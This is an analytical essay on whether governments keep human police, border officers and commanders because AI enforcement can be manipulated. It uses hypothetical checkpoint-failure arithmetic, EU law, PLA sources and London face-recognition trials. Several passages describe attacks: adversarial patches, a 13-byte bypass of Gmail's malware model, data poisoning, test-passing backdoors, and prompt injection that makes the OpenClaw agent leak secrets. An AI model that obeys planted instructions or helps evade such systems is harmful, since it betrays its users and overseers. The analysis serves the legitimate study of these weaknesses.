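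The study did not cover hacking or decoys meant to cause false alarms, and its drone tests reveal little about a police camera a few metres from a face. Later research on pedestrian detectors has mixed results. Yan and colleagues ran 20 physical trials at each combination of distance and angle and report relatively stable success, but according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, studies in this field often present isolated successes.

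The US military doesn't know how vulnerable its own systems are. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme of realistic exercises because most demonstrations of adversarial attacks had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It also says the military has limited ability to test deployed systems for these weaknesses, so the lack of demonstrations is only weak evidence of safety. The testing methods were still being developed in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the work.

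Russian soldiers have since tried visual deception in the field. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes lorries in occupied Ukraine painted with black-and-white stripes, which experts believe are meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Nobody has published measurements of how well the stripes work. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, said that a human can easily see through the disguise and that Ukraine could retrain its software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. He said Russia could then change the paint. A second pattern, of swirls, has already appeared. According to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026), the paint makes the trucks easier for human pilots to spot and doesn't work against heat sensors.

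Text and files are easier to attack than cameras, because an attacker doesn't have to worry about printing, distance or light. Zhang and colleagues set digital attacks aside because an enemy would first have to break into the military's network. But attackers often don't need to break in when the software's job is to read what outsiders send. Google's email service, for example, uses a small AI model to decide which security scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that changing 13 bytes fooled this model in 90% of cases, and they got a malicious file past Gmail's defences to their own account. An instruction planted in a seized document reaches a police system in much the same way.

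But Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues also report that few real criminals have used mathematically designed attacks of this kind against working systems. The usual explanation is that there is nearly always an easier way. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly considers hacking often more practical than adversarial examples for someone who already has access to the system. The rarity of these attacks therefore does not mean that AI is safe from an intelligence service, which may prefer an easier method such as stealing a password.

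### Two hundred checkpoints

An example with invented figures shows how average losses can differ from the risk of a general failure. A ruler has 200 checkpoints, each with one officer. In any year, each officer independently has a 5% chance of being bribable. A checkpoint counts as open if someone who knows its weakness can get through.

On average, 10 checkpoints are open. In 93% of years the number is between 5 and 15, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. The chance that all 200 are open is 0.05^200, or about one in 10^260.

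The ruler then replaces the officers with 200 copies of one AI model. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds a universal bypass, a trick that works on every copy. An average of 4 checkpoints are open, fewer than half as many as before, but in 98% of years none is open and in the other 2% all 200 are.

On these figures, a ruler who most fears a general failure would keep the officers, but this assumes that officers fail independently. If there is also a 3% chance each year that all the officers defect together, the average number of open checkpoints with officers rises to 15.7, and a general failure becomes more likely with people (3%) than with machines (2%). Common-mode failure in machines is therefore not enough to support the argument from manipulation, which also requires that human forces be less likely to fail together.

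### Requiring both to agree

The ruler could also keep the officers, install the model and let a traveller through only if both approve. Any one checkpoint is then open only if both fail. If officers fail only independently, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Joint defection raises an officer's chance of failing to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.85%, and the chance that the checkpoint is open to 0.0785 × 0.02, or about 0.16%.

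| Who checks travellers | Average number open | Chance that all are open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, bribery only | 10 | Practically zero | Almost 100% |
| Officers, with joint defection | 15.7 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| One shared model | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Both, bribery only | 0.2 | Practically zero | 2% |
| Both, with joint defection | 0.3 | 0.06% | 2% |

Adding officers to the machine makes a general failure much less likely, but it does little against a spy who needs to cross only once. At least one of the 200 officers is almost certainly corrupt, so if the spy has a universal bypass, his chance of an open checkpoint stays at 2%. He still has to find a corrupt officer, which is risky, so the officers give some protection that the table does not show.

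The figures also depend on the assumption that officer and machine fail for unrelated reasons. The striped trucks fit this assumption well because the paint that may fool the software draws a pilot's attention, but a morphed passport fits it poorly because it looks right to both the officer and the machine.

Requiring both the officer and the model to approve each traveller causes more wrongful refusals. Suppose officers turn away 2% of honest travellers by mistake and the model turns away 3%. If these errors are independent, the two together refuse 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. With 1,000 honest travellers a day at each checkpoint, officers alone would wrongly refuse 4,000 people a day across the country, the model alone 6,000, and the two together almost 9,900. The ruler needs more staff to recheck these people. He will also be tempted to let officers overrule the model, but then a corrupt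 officer could again let someone through alone. Letting officers work without the model whenever they reported a technical fault would create the same weakness. One bribed American border officer used that excuse.

The other drawback is that officers can still stop the work. If either the officer or the machine can refuse a traveller, officers who walk out can close every checkpoint, even though they can't open any without the machine. They can also decline to arrest the people it flags. The arrangement that best protects a ruler against bribery and evasion therefore leaves him dependent on officers whose obedience he may be trying to do without.

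### Changing the assumptions

Suppose four suppliers each provide the model for 50 checkpoints, and each model independently has a 2% chance of a bypass. The average stays at 4 open checkpoints, and the chance that all 200 are open falls to 0.02^4, or about one in six million. But the chance that at least one group is open rises from 2% to 7.8%. Using different models therefore protects a ruler against every checkpoint failing at once, but helps an enemy who needs only one weak supplier.

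A bypass for one model may also work on others. Attacks that Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues designed on a separately trained copy of the Gmail model worked on the original 35% of the time. Attackers who trained several copies succeeded much more often, nearly as often as with a direct attack. In a small image test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge of a model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. If a bypass for one of the four suppliers' models had a 35% chance of working on each of the others, the chance that all 200 checkpoints were open would be about 0.4%, far more than one in six million but well below the 2% for a single model. The average number open would double to about 8.

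A universal bypass opens a checkpoint only to people who know it. A smuggler has a reason to keep it secret, because the more people use it, the sooner someone will notice and fix the fault. A protest movement might instead publish it on the day it mattered most. A corrupt officer is harder to share, because he can let only so many cars through his lane without attracting attention.

Suppose the ruler notices the bypass after 30 days and repairs it in seven. All 200 checkpoints are open for 37 days, or 7,400 checkpoint-days. With a 2% chance of this happening each year, the average is 148 checkpoint-days a year. Ten corrupt officers who keep their posts all year account for 3,650. Even if nobody noticed the bypass for a full year, the machines' average would be 1,460. Fast repair lowers that average, but it doesn't help if the enemy needs the checkpoints open for only one night.

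Fixes can also be incomplete. Google deployed a stronger version of its Gmail model, but a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes instead of 13 still succeeded against it 20% of the time.

The example assumes a 2% annual chance of a bypass, but the ruler doesn't know that figure. If he has used the model for ten years without a general failure, the true chance could still be as high as 26% a year, because a risk of that size produces ten clean years about one time in twenty. Testing helps with ordinary weaknesses but not much with a backdoor designed to pass the tests. Machines become more likely than human enforcers to fail generally if the chance of a bypass exceeds 3%, and no ruler could learn from experience whether it is 2% or 4%.

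The chance of joint defection is just as uncertain. Ten years without a mutiny are also compatible with a risk of 26% a year, and a force that has always obeyed may still refuse one particular order. Bribery threatens rulers least, and its risk is easier to estimate because it happens often enough for investigators to count cases, although they miss many.

An enemy who has found a bypass may save it for a war or an uprising, when officers are also most likely to refuse orders. Suppose that one year in ten brings a crisis, in which the chance of joint defection is 30% and the chance of a bypass is 20%, and that neither happens in other years. The averages are still 3% and 2%, but the chance that both happen in the same year rises tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.6%. A double check therefore still helps prevent a general failure, but much less than the earlier calculation suggested. Models may also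 get worse in a crisis without any attack, if Eddie Yang is right about the effects of self-censorship.

### Which ruler should fear which failure

A ruler who faces **foreign intelligence services** has the most reason to fear manipulation of AI. These services have time, money and specialists, and can study a system for years without using what they find. They can also recruit people, and a corrupt officer may be the easier target for a single border crossing. But one bribed guard can let in one team or reveal one leader's movements, while an intruder in a connected camera network may be able to follow everyone it films. This ruler should worry less about patterned clothing than about backdoors and system compromise, which human watchers who use the same network don't protect him against.

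During mass protests, a ruler should usually fear disobedience by his own officers more than manipulation of his AI. Protesters rarely have the skills of an intelligence service, and a method of fooling the AI that they share with thousands of people soon reaches the police too. Soldiers may have relatives in the crowd, and one refusal can lead to others. AI reduces the risk of disobedience if it lets a ruler use fewer and more carefully chosen people.

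Surveillance does not eliminate protest. Carrozza and colleagues note that the Chinese protests of 2022 against Covid restrictions grew over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance, and argue that surveillance does not remove grievances such as unpaid wages or seized land. They add that people who know the state is watching them may trust it less, which could make protest more likely. Even with perfectly secure cameras, a ruler would still need people, or eventually machines, to confront those the cameras identify.

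An elected government has to judge refusals differently. If officers refuse an unlawful order to fire on a crowd, the prime minister may count it as a failure, but courts and voters see it as a protection. A democracy that counted every refusal as a failure would conclude too easily that machines are safer than human officers.

For a ruler who fears **his own generals**, the danger is who controls the machines. Insiders don't have to fool a model if they hold the passwords, choose the supplier or employ the engineers. Automation can also make plotting easier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person a plotter approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. If he has to approach 20 commanders, the chance that nobody reports him is 0.9^20, or 12%. If he has to approach only three technicians who control the automated forces, the chance is 73%.

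This ruler would gain a great deal from machines that obeyed only him, because insiders are the most common cause of a dictator's violent or irregular fall. But he probably can't inspect the software himself, and the people who inspect it for him are insiders too. Dividing control among rival services makes a takeover harder, but it brings back some of the dependence on other people that he wanted to escape.

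## What governments leave to people, and the reasons they give

If governments keep people in enforcement jobs because they fear AI could be manipulated, that fear should affect which tasks they automate and the reasons they record for not automating the rest. Enforcement consists of watching people, deciding whom to act against, arresting them, and commanding the officers or soldiers involved. Governments have automated much of the watching and some of the work that leads to a decision, but very little of the arresting or commanding.

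### Watching

When police use face recognition cameras, software checks every face and officers review only the alerts. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces this way in the year to September 2025. No officer could have compared each passer-by with a watchlist of thousands of people, so the software mostly did work that nobody had done before.

The Chinese army's purchase requests show how one large security organisation prepares for deception. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many concern security at military bases. One was for more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and others were for robot dogs.

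Some of the buyers were clearly thinking about attack, because they asked for software that could recognise people in masks, cameras with "anti-spoofing features", liveness detection, and AI tools that could find backdoors in computer systems. In each case they responded to possible deception by looking for better technology. The requests do not show whether the army also kept its sentries, or whether the products worked. Small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest that many of the requests were for trials.

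Other requests were for tools to search phones and social media for signs of gambling, forbidden websites or software that evades censorship. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. They think the army may be looking for insider threats, which would mean it is using AI to guard against weaknesses in its own people.

### Deciding whom to act against

Chinese rules leave decisions to officials, at least on paper. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), a translation of official guidance for Chinese government departments, describes AI models as assistants to staff and aids to decisions. Its suggested uses include "social governance", a broad official term that covers keeping public order.

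On 8 May 2026, three Chinese central agencies issued a policy on AI agents that leaves the final decision to the user. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the country's first systematic treatment of the subject. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk fields, including public safety, will have to meet compulsory standards, and that their suppliers will have to register them with the government and recall faulty ones. Developers must also protect agents against data poisoning and algorithm manipulation, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

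Chinese regulators therefore know about these attacks. But accounts of the policy describe protection against them as the developer's job, and do not cite attacks as the reason for leaving the final decision to users. The policy also lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, which can happen without an attacker. The regulators are not trying to keep agents out of the economy, since the policy aims for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027.

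China restricted one AI system because it was exposed to attack. OpenClaw, a program by an Austrian developer, lets an AI model read a user's messages and files and act on the user's behalf. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies received notices warning them not to install it on office computers, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. Some employees could not use it even on personal phones connected to the office network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval first.

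Security experts had warned that OpenClaw could see private data, communicate with the outside world and read untrusted material. An attacker can exploit this combination by planting an instruction that makes the agent send them secrets. Bloomberg's report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026). But the vulnerability database of China's industry ministry published security guidelines for the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

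Fear of attack slowed automation here, since clerks who might have given work to OpenClaw had to keep doing it themselves. However, the notices applied only to one foreign program that staff had begun installing on their own initiative. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering millions of yuan to companies that built products on it. On 1 July, a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that use agents, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The authorities seem to have preferred agents they could control to offices without agents.

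The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has also warned about polluted training data. The state newspaper *China Daily* reported the ministry's statement of 5 August 2025 in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025). The ministry cited research in which making just 0.01% of the training text false increased harmful outputs by 11.2%. It also said that false text written by AI can enter the training data of later models and compound the errors.

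Most of what Zou reports from the statement concerns bad data, whether or not anyone planted it. Lan (2025), in *Fact Check*, a column in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, presents deliberate data poisoning as one of the risks the ministry raised. In Zou's article, two academics discuss deliberate attacks most fully. One of them, Zhang Xi, cites foreign models that produce separatist content about Tibet, so his definition of poisoning includes political opinions the party forbids as well as data that makes a model fail at its task.

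The ministry proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and data cleaning. Zou does not report any suggestion that people should do the work instead. The ministry issued a second warning, about data poisoning, on 21 April 2026. The research firm Trivium China reports that on the same day the State Council, China's cabinet, published a document encouraging state-owned companies to adopt AI agents.

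### Human review in European law

Democracies have more detailed rules about who must check a machine's decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so whether police need two reviewers may vary by country. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

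A related rule has applied since February 2025. Police using live face recognition in public may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. This rule does not require two reviewers.

The Act's preamble justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. Article 15 separately requires developers of high-risk systems to protect them against data poisoning and adversarial examples. European lawmakers therefore knew about manipulation, but they prescribed technical defences against it and required human reviewers mainly to protect people from the system's mistakes.

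The two-person rule fits that purpose. The reviewers look at matches, so they can catch a false positive, including one an attacker has created to get an innocent person arrested, but not someone who has evaded the camera, because evasion produces no match to review. A government that kept people in the process because it feared evasion would have some of them check faces and files the machine had cleared.

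### Whether reviewers overrule the machine

A human check protects against manipulation only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the machine. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police's early trials of live face recognition and published a report on them in 2019. They could analyse 42 alerts.

| What happened to the alert | Number |
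|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

The officers overruled the system in 38% of cases, but of the 22 matches they accepted and could check in person, 14 were wrong. Talking to people in the street corrected many more errors than looking at the screen, because the officers could ask for a name and see documents. This is a reason to keep an officer at the scene, although it does not help when the system has issued no alert.

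The software has improved greatly since then. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted only 10 false alerts out of about 2,000. With one false alert in 200, officers have good reason to trust the system, but that trust would also make them less likely to question an alert that an attacker had engineered.

Rules on review also fail when officers ignore them. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people based on face recognition matches, with no other evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments were breaking their own rules. In wartime, reviewers may have very little time. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each man an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli army said that its analysts examined targets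 independently.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. The number of reviewers a state employs is therefore poor evidence of how well it has protected itself against manipulation.

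### Making the arrest

After software finds a suspect and an official approves the match, someone usually has to go and detain the person. Lian calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem", borrowing a term for the final stretch of a delivery route. In the abstract of his article, he writes that "seeing is not enforcing" and predicts that autocrats' costs will rise in unexpected ways.

Better surveillance might create more work for human officers. Suppose cameras identify 1,000 wanted people a day and each arrest takes two officers four hours. The police then need 1,000 officers on eight-hour shifts to make the arrests. If better software finds twice as many people, they need 2,000. Automating surveillance could therefore make a ruler more dependent on the officers who make arrests, and give those officers more opportunities to refuse or take bribes.

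Some evidence suggests that surveillance creates work of this kind. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. The systems led to more arrests of political activists and higher local spending on public security. That spending includes equipment as well as wages, so the increase does not prove that the counties employed more police. The systems were also older than today's face recognition.

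Surveillance could also reduce the need for arrests by scaring people into staying home. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), compared Chinese government contracts for face recognition with records of unrest. Local governments bought more of the software after unrest, and places that had bought more later had less unrest. These results do not show that police departments hired fewer officers. Testing that would require comparing police staffing before and after the purchases, with street officers counted separately from desk staff.

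A state can also punish people without touching them. A traffic camera can trigger a fine automatically, and the officials in Henan confined depositors by changing the colour of a code on their phones. Iranian police have warned car owners by text that they would impound cars in which women had uncovered their hair. But someone still has to tow the car, and an officer may eventually have to confront a person who ignores a fine or a red code. Remote punishment works best on people who have something to lose and are not yet in open revolt.

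Robots cannot yet do much of an arresting officer's work. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It could not climb stairs and officers had to accompany it, which were bigger problems than the risk of hacking. The city retired it after a few months.

Public opinion can stop police from using a robot even if it works. In 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Hacking was not the main objection. An officer would have operated the robot, so the policy would have kept human judgement.

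### Commanding

China's military press says openly and often that people must stay in command. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, August 2026) reports a study of the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, about 57,000 of which dealt with AI, command or party control.

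He searched the full text for word combinations meaning, for example, that "the commander decides" or that humans bear final responsibility. The number of articles saying that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. These counts measure how often the newspaper uses such language, and nobody read the articles to classify them.

Much of the increase came from the newspaper publishing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share insisting on human authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing almost as fast as those insisting on human authority. The newspaper kept repeating its position as it wrote more about AI, but these figures don't show that the army became much more worried.

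The newspaper's stated reason for keeping humans in command is that only they can bear the risks and responsibility of war, because nobody can hold an algorithm to account. Lim found that articles defended human command in operational language well over 20 times as often as in the language of party control. He warns that this count measures wording rather than motive. An officer who praises human judgement may also be defending his profession against machines and political officials. The newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so it shows the army's public position rather than what officers privately believe.

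Meanwhile, the army has been losing the commanders it calls irreplaceable. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of joint staff. That left the commission with only two members, Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection. The other five men Xi had appointed to it in 2022 were gone. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have a permanent holder.

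Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the damage done by the purges. Probasco and colleagues think the army may want AI that supports decisions partly because it distrusts its officers' decision-making, which is a doubt about their skill rather than their loyalty. Nobody has published evidence that a machine has taken over a purged general's authority. His post is more likely to be empty or held by an acting commander.

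The purges could also weaken the AI that Xi is counting on. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that his unit is ready for war, even if it is not. A model trained on such reports will learn to classify unprepared units as ready. Lim notes that the danger is greatest for software that uses reports on readiness, supplies and personnel, and smaller for systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines.

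The newspaper discusses the two parts of this problem separately. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality or management of training data, with the yearly count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 forbade "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article saying that fear of the purges could lead officers to file false reports that would corrupt military AI. Either the army has not seen the connection, or it cannot criticise Xi's campaign in print.

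Like false reports of this kind, self-censorship damages a model without anyone attacking it. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of Eddie Yang's study, which tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. In the study, AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased, and more data did not easily solve the problem. A ruler who understood this might keep more human enforcers, but they would be of little use if they were the same people who were afraid to tell him the truth.

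### What military experts say about attack

Chinese specialists discuss attacks on AI more directly than the statements about command do. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. The writers included army officers, defence engineers and academics.

Some warned that adversarial examples could deceive neural networks. Others feared that an enemy would tamper with algorithms, contaminate training data or take control of the systems. One group pointed out that even the American military suffered a cyberattack on its Nevada drone base in 2011. Some also argued that AI is harder to trust because a military may not know whether an enemy is already inside its networks.

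These articles are good evidence that people around the Chinese army knew about manipulation years ago, but poor evidence of how much it worried them, because Bresnick chose the 59 for their discussion of problems. The experts also had many other complaints, including that AI was hard to explain, control and predict, and that China had too little combat data because it had not fought a war for over 40 years.

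They mainly recommended technical defenses against attack, including networks that keep working after losing a part, "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device, and software that looks for vulnerabilities. At least one expert urged caution in using military AI at all. The later purchase requests for anti-spoofing cameras and backdoor detection are consistent with these recommendations, but there is no evidence that the articles influenced the buyers.

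The American military connects adversarial attacks and human control more closely. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires measures to limit the consequences of failures, which it defines to include those caused by enemy cyberattacks, spoofing and decoys. An enemy's ability to fool a weapon is therefore one of several official reasons for careful design. But the directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and it allows a weapon that meets its conditions to select and attack targets without further human input.

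### Separating fear of attack from other reasons

Most of these governments have several reasons to keep human enforcers, and any one of them might be enough. The only way to tell the reasons apart is to look for cases where they would lead to different decisions.

| Main reason for keeping people | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of attack | People work where opponents can reach the system, check what it has passed as harmless, and return to posts after an attack |
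| Law | Automation follows soon after the law changes, or begins in tasks the law does not cover |
| Accountability | A named person approves each decision, even if he has no time to check it |
| Professional interest | Warnings come mainly from people whose jobs are at risk, and powerful services keep more staff |
| Immature robots | Automation follows as soon as a machine can do the physical work cheaply, even if it is easy to fool |

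The time reviewers have for each decision is especially good evidence of why an agency keeps them. One person can accept responsibility for 1,000 decisions a day by signing them, but cannot examine 1,000 files for signs of manipulation. The desire for a responsible human therefore explains twenty-second reviews better than a fear of attack does. An agency that feared attack would give reviewers the original documents, enough time to read them, and authority to stop the system.

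Comparing posts would also help. Suppose a police force uses the same AI model in two offices, one to sort tips from the public and the other to schedule patrols from internal records. Outsiders can plant instructions in the tips much more easily than in the records. If the force kept people reading tips but automated the scheduling, fear of attack would be a plausible reason. That explanation would be more convincing if the force had first tested the model against planted instructions, and if the law and the harm from errors were similar for both jobs.

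The postponement of the EU rule to December 2027 makes it possible to test whether police forces add second reviewers because the law requires it. Forces that wait until then would be following a legal requirement. Any that add them earlier must have another reason, perhaps fear of attack, concern about wrongful arrest or a wish to prepare for the deadline. Their internal instructions might show which.

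Professional self-interest is harder to separate from expert judgment, because the people who understand a job best are often those who would lose it. The *People's Liberation Army Daily* may be right that commanders are indispensable, but it is hardly neutral. A similar warning would be more persuasive from an auditor or a finance ministry, which would save money by cutting the posts.

Public documents also understate the fear of attack. A police force has good reason not to announce that a certain kind of mask defeats its cameras, and citing accountability sounds better than admitting that its systems can be fooled. Chinese experts may risk their careers by criticising military systems. Silence is therefore weak evidence that there is no fear. However, Chinese ministries, the EU and the American military all discuss manipulation in public, and they usually respond by asking for better protection.

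The best test is still how a government responds to a successful attack on a working system. Russia's shutdown of the Kremlin's closed cameras after the news from Tehran comes close, but the shutdown was reportedly temporary. When Bortnikov questioned fully digital government, he did not say which posts people should keep.
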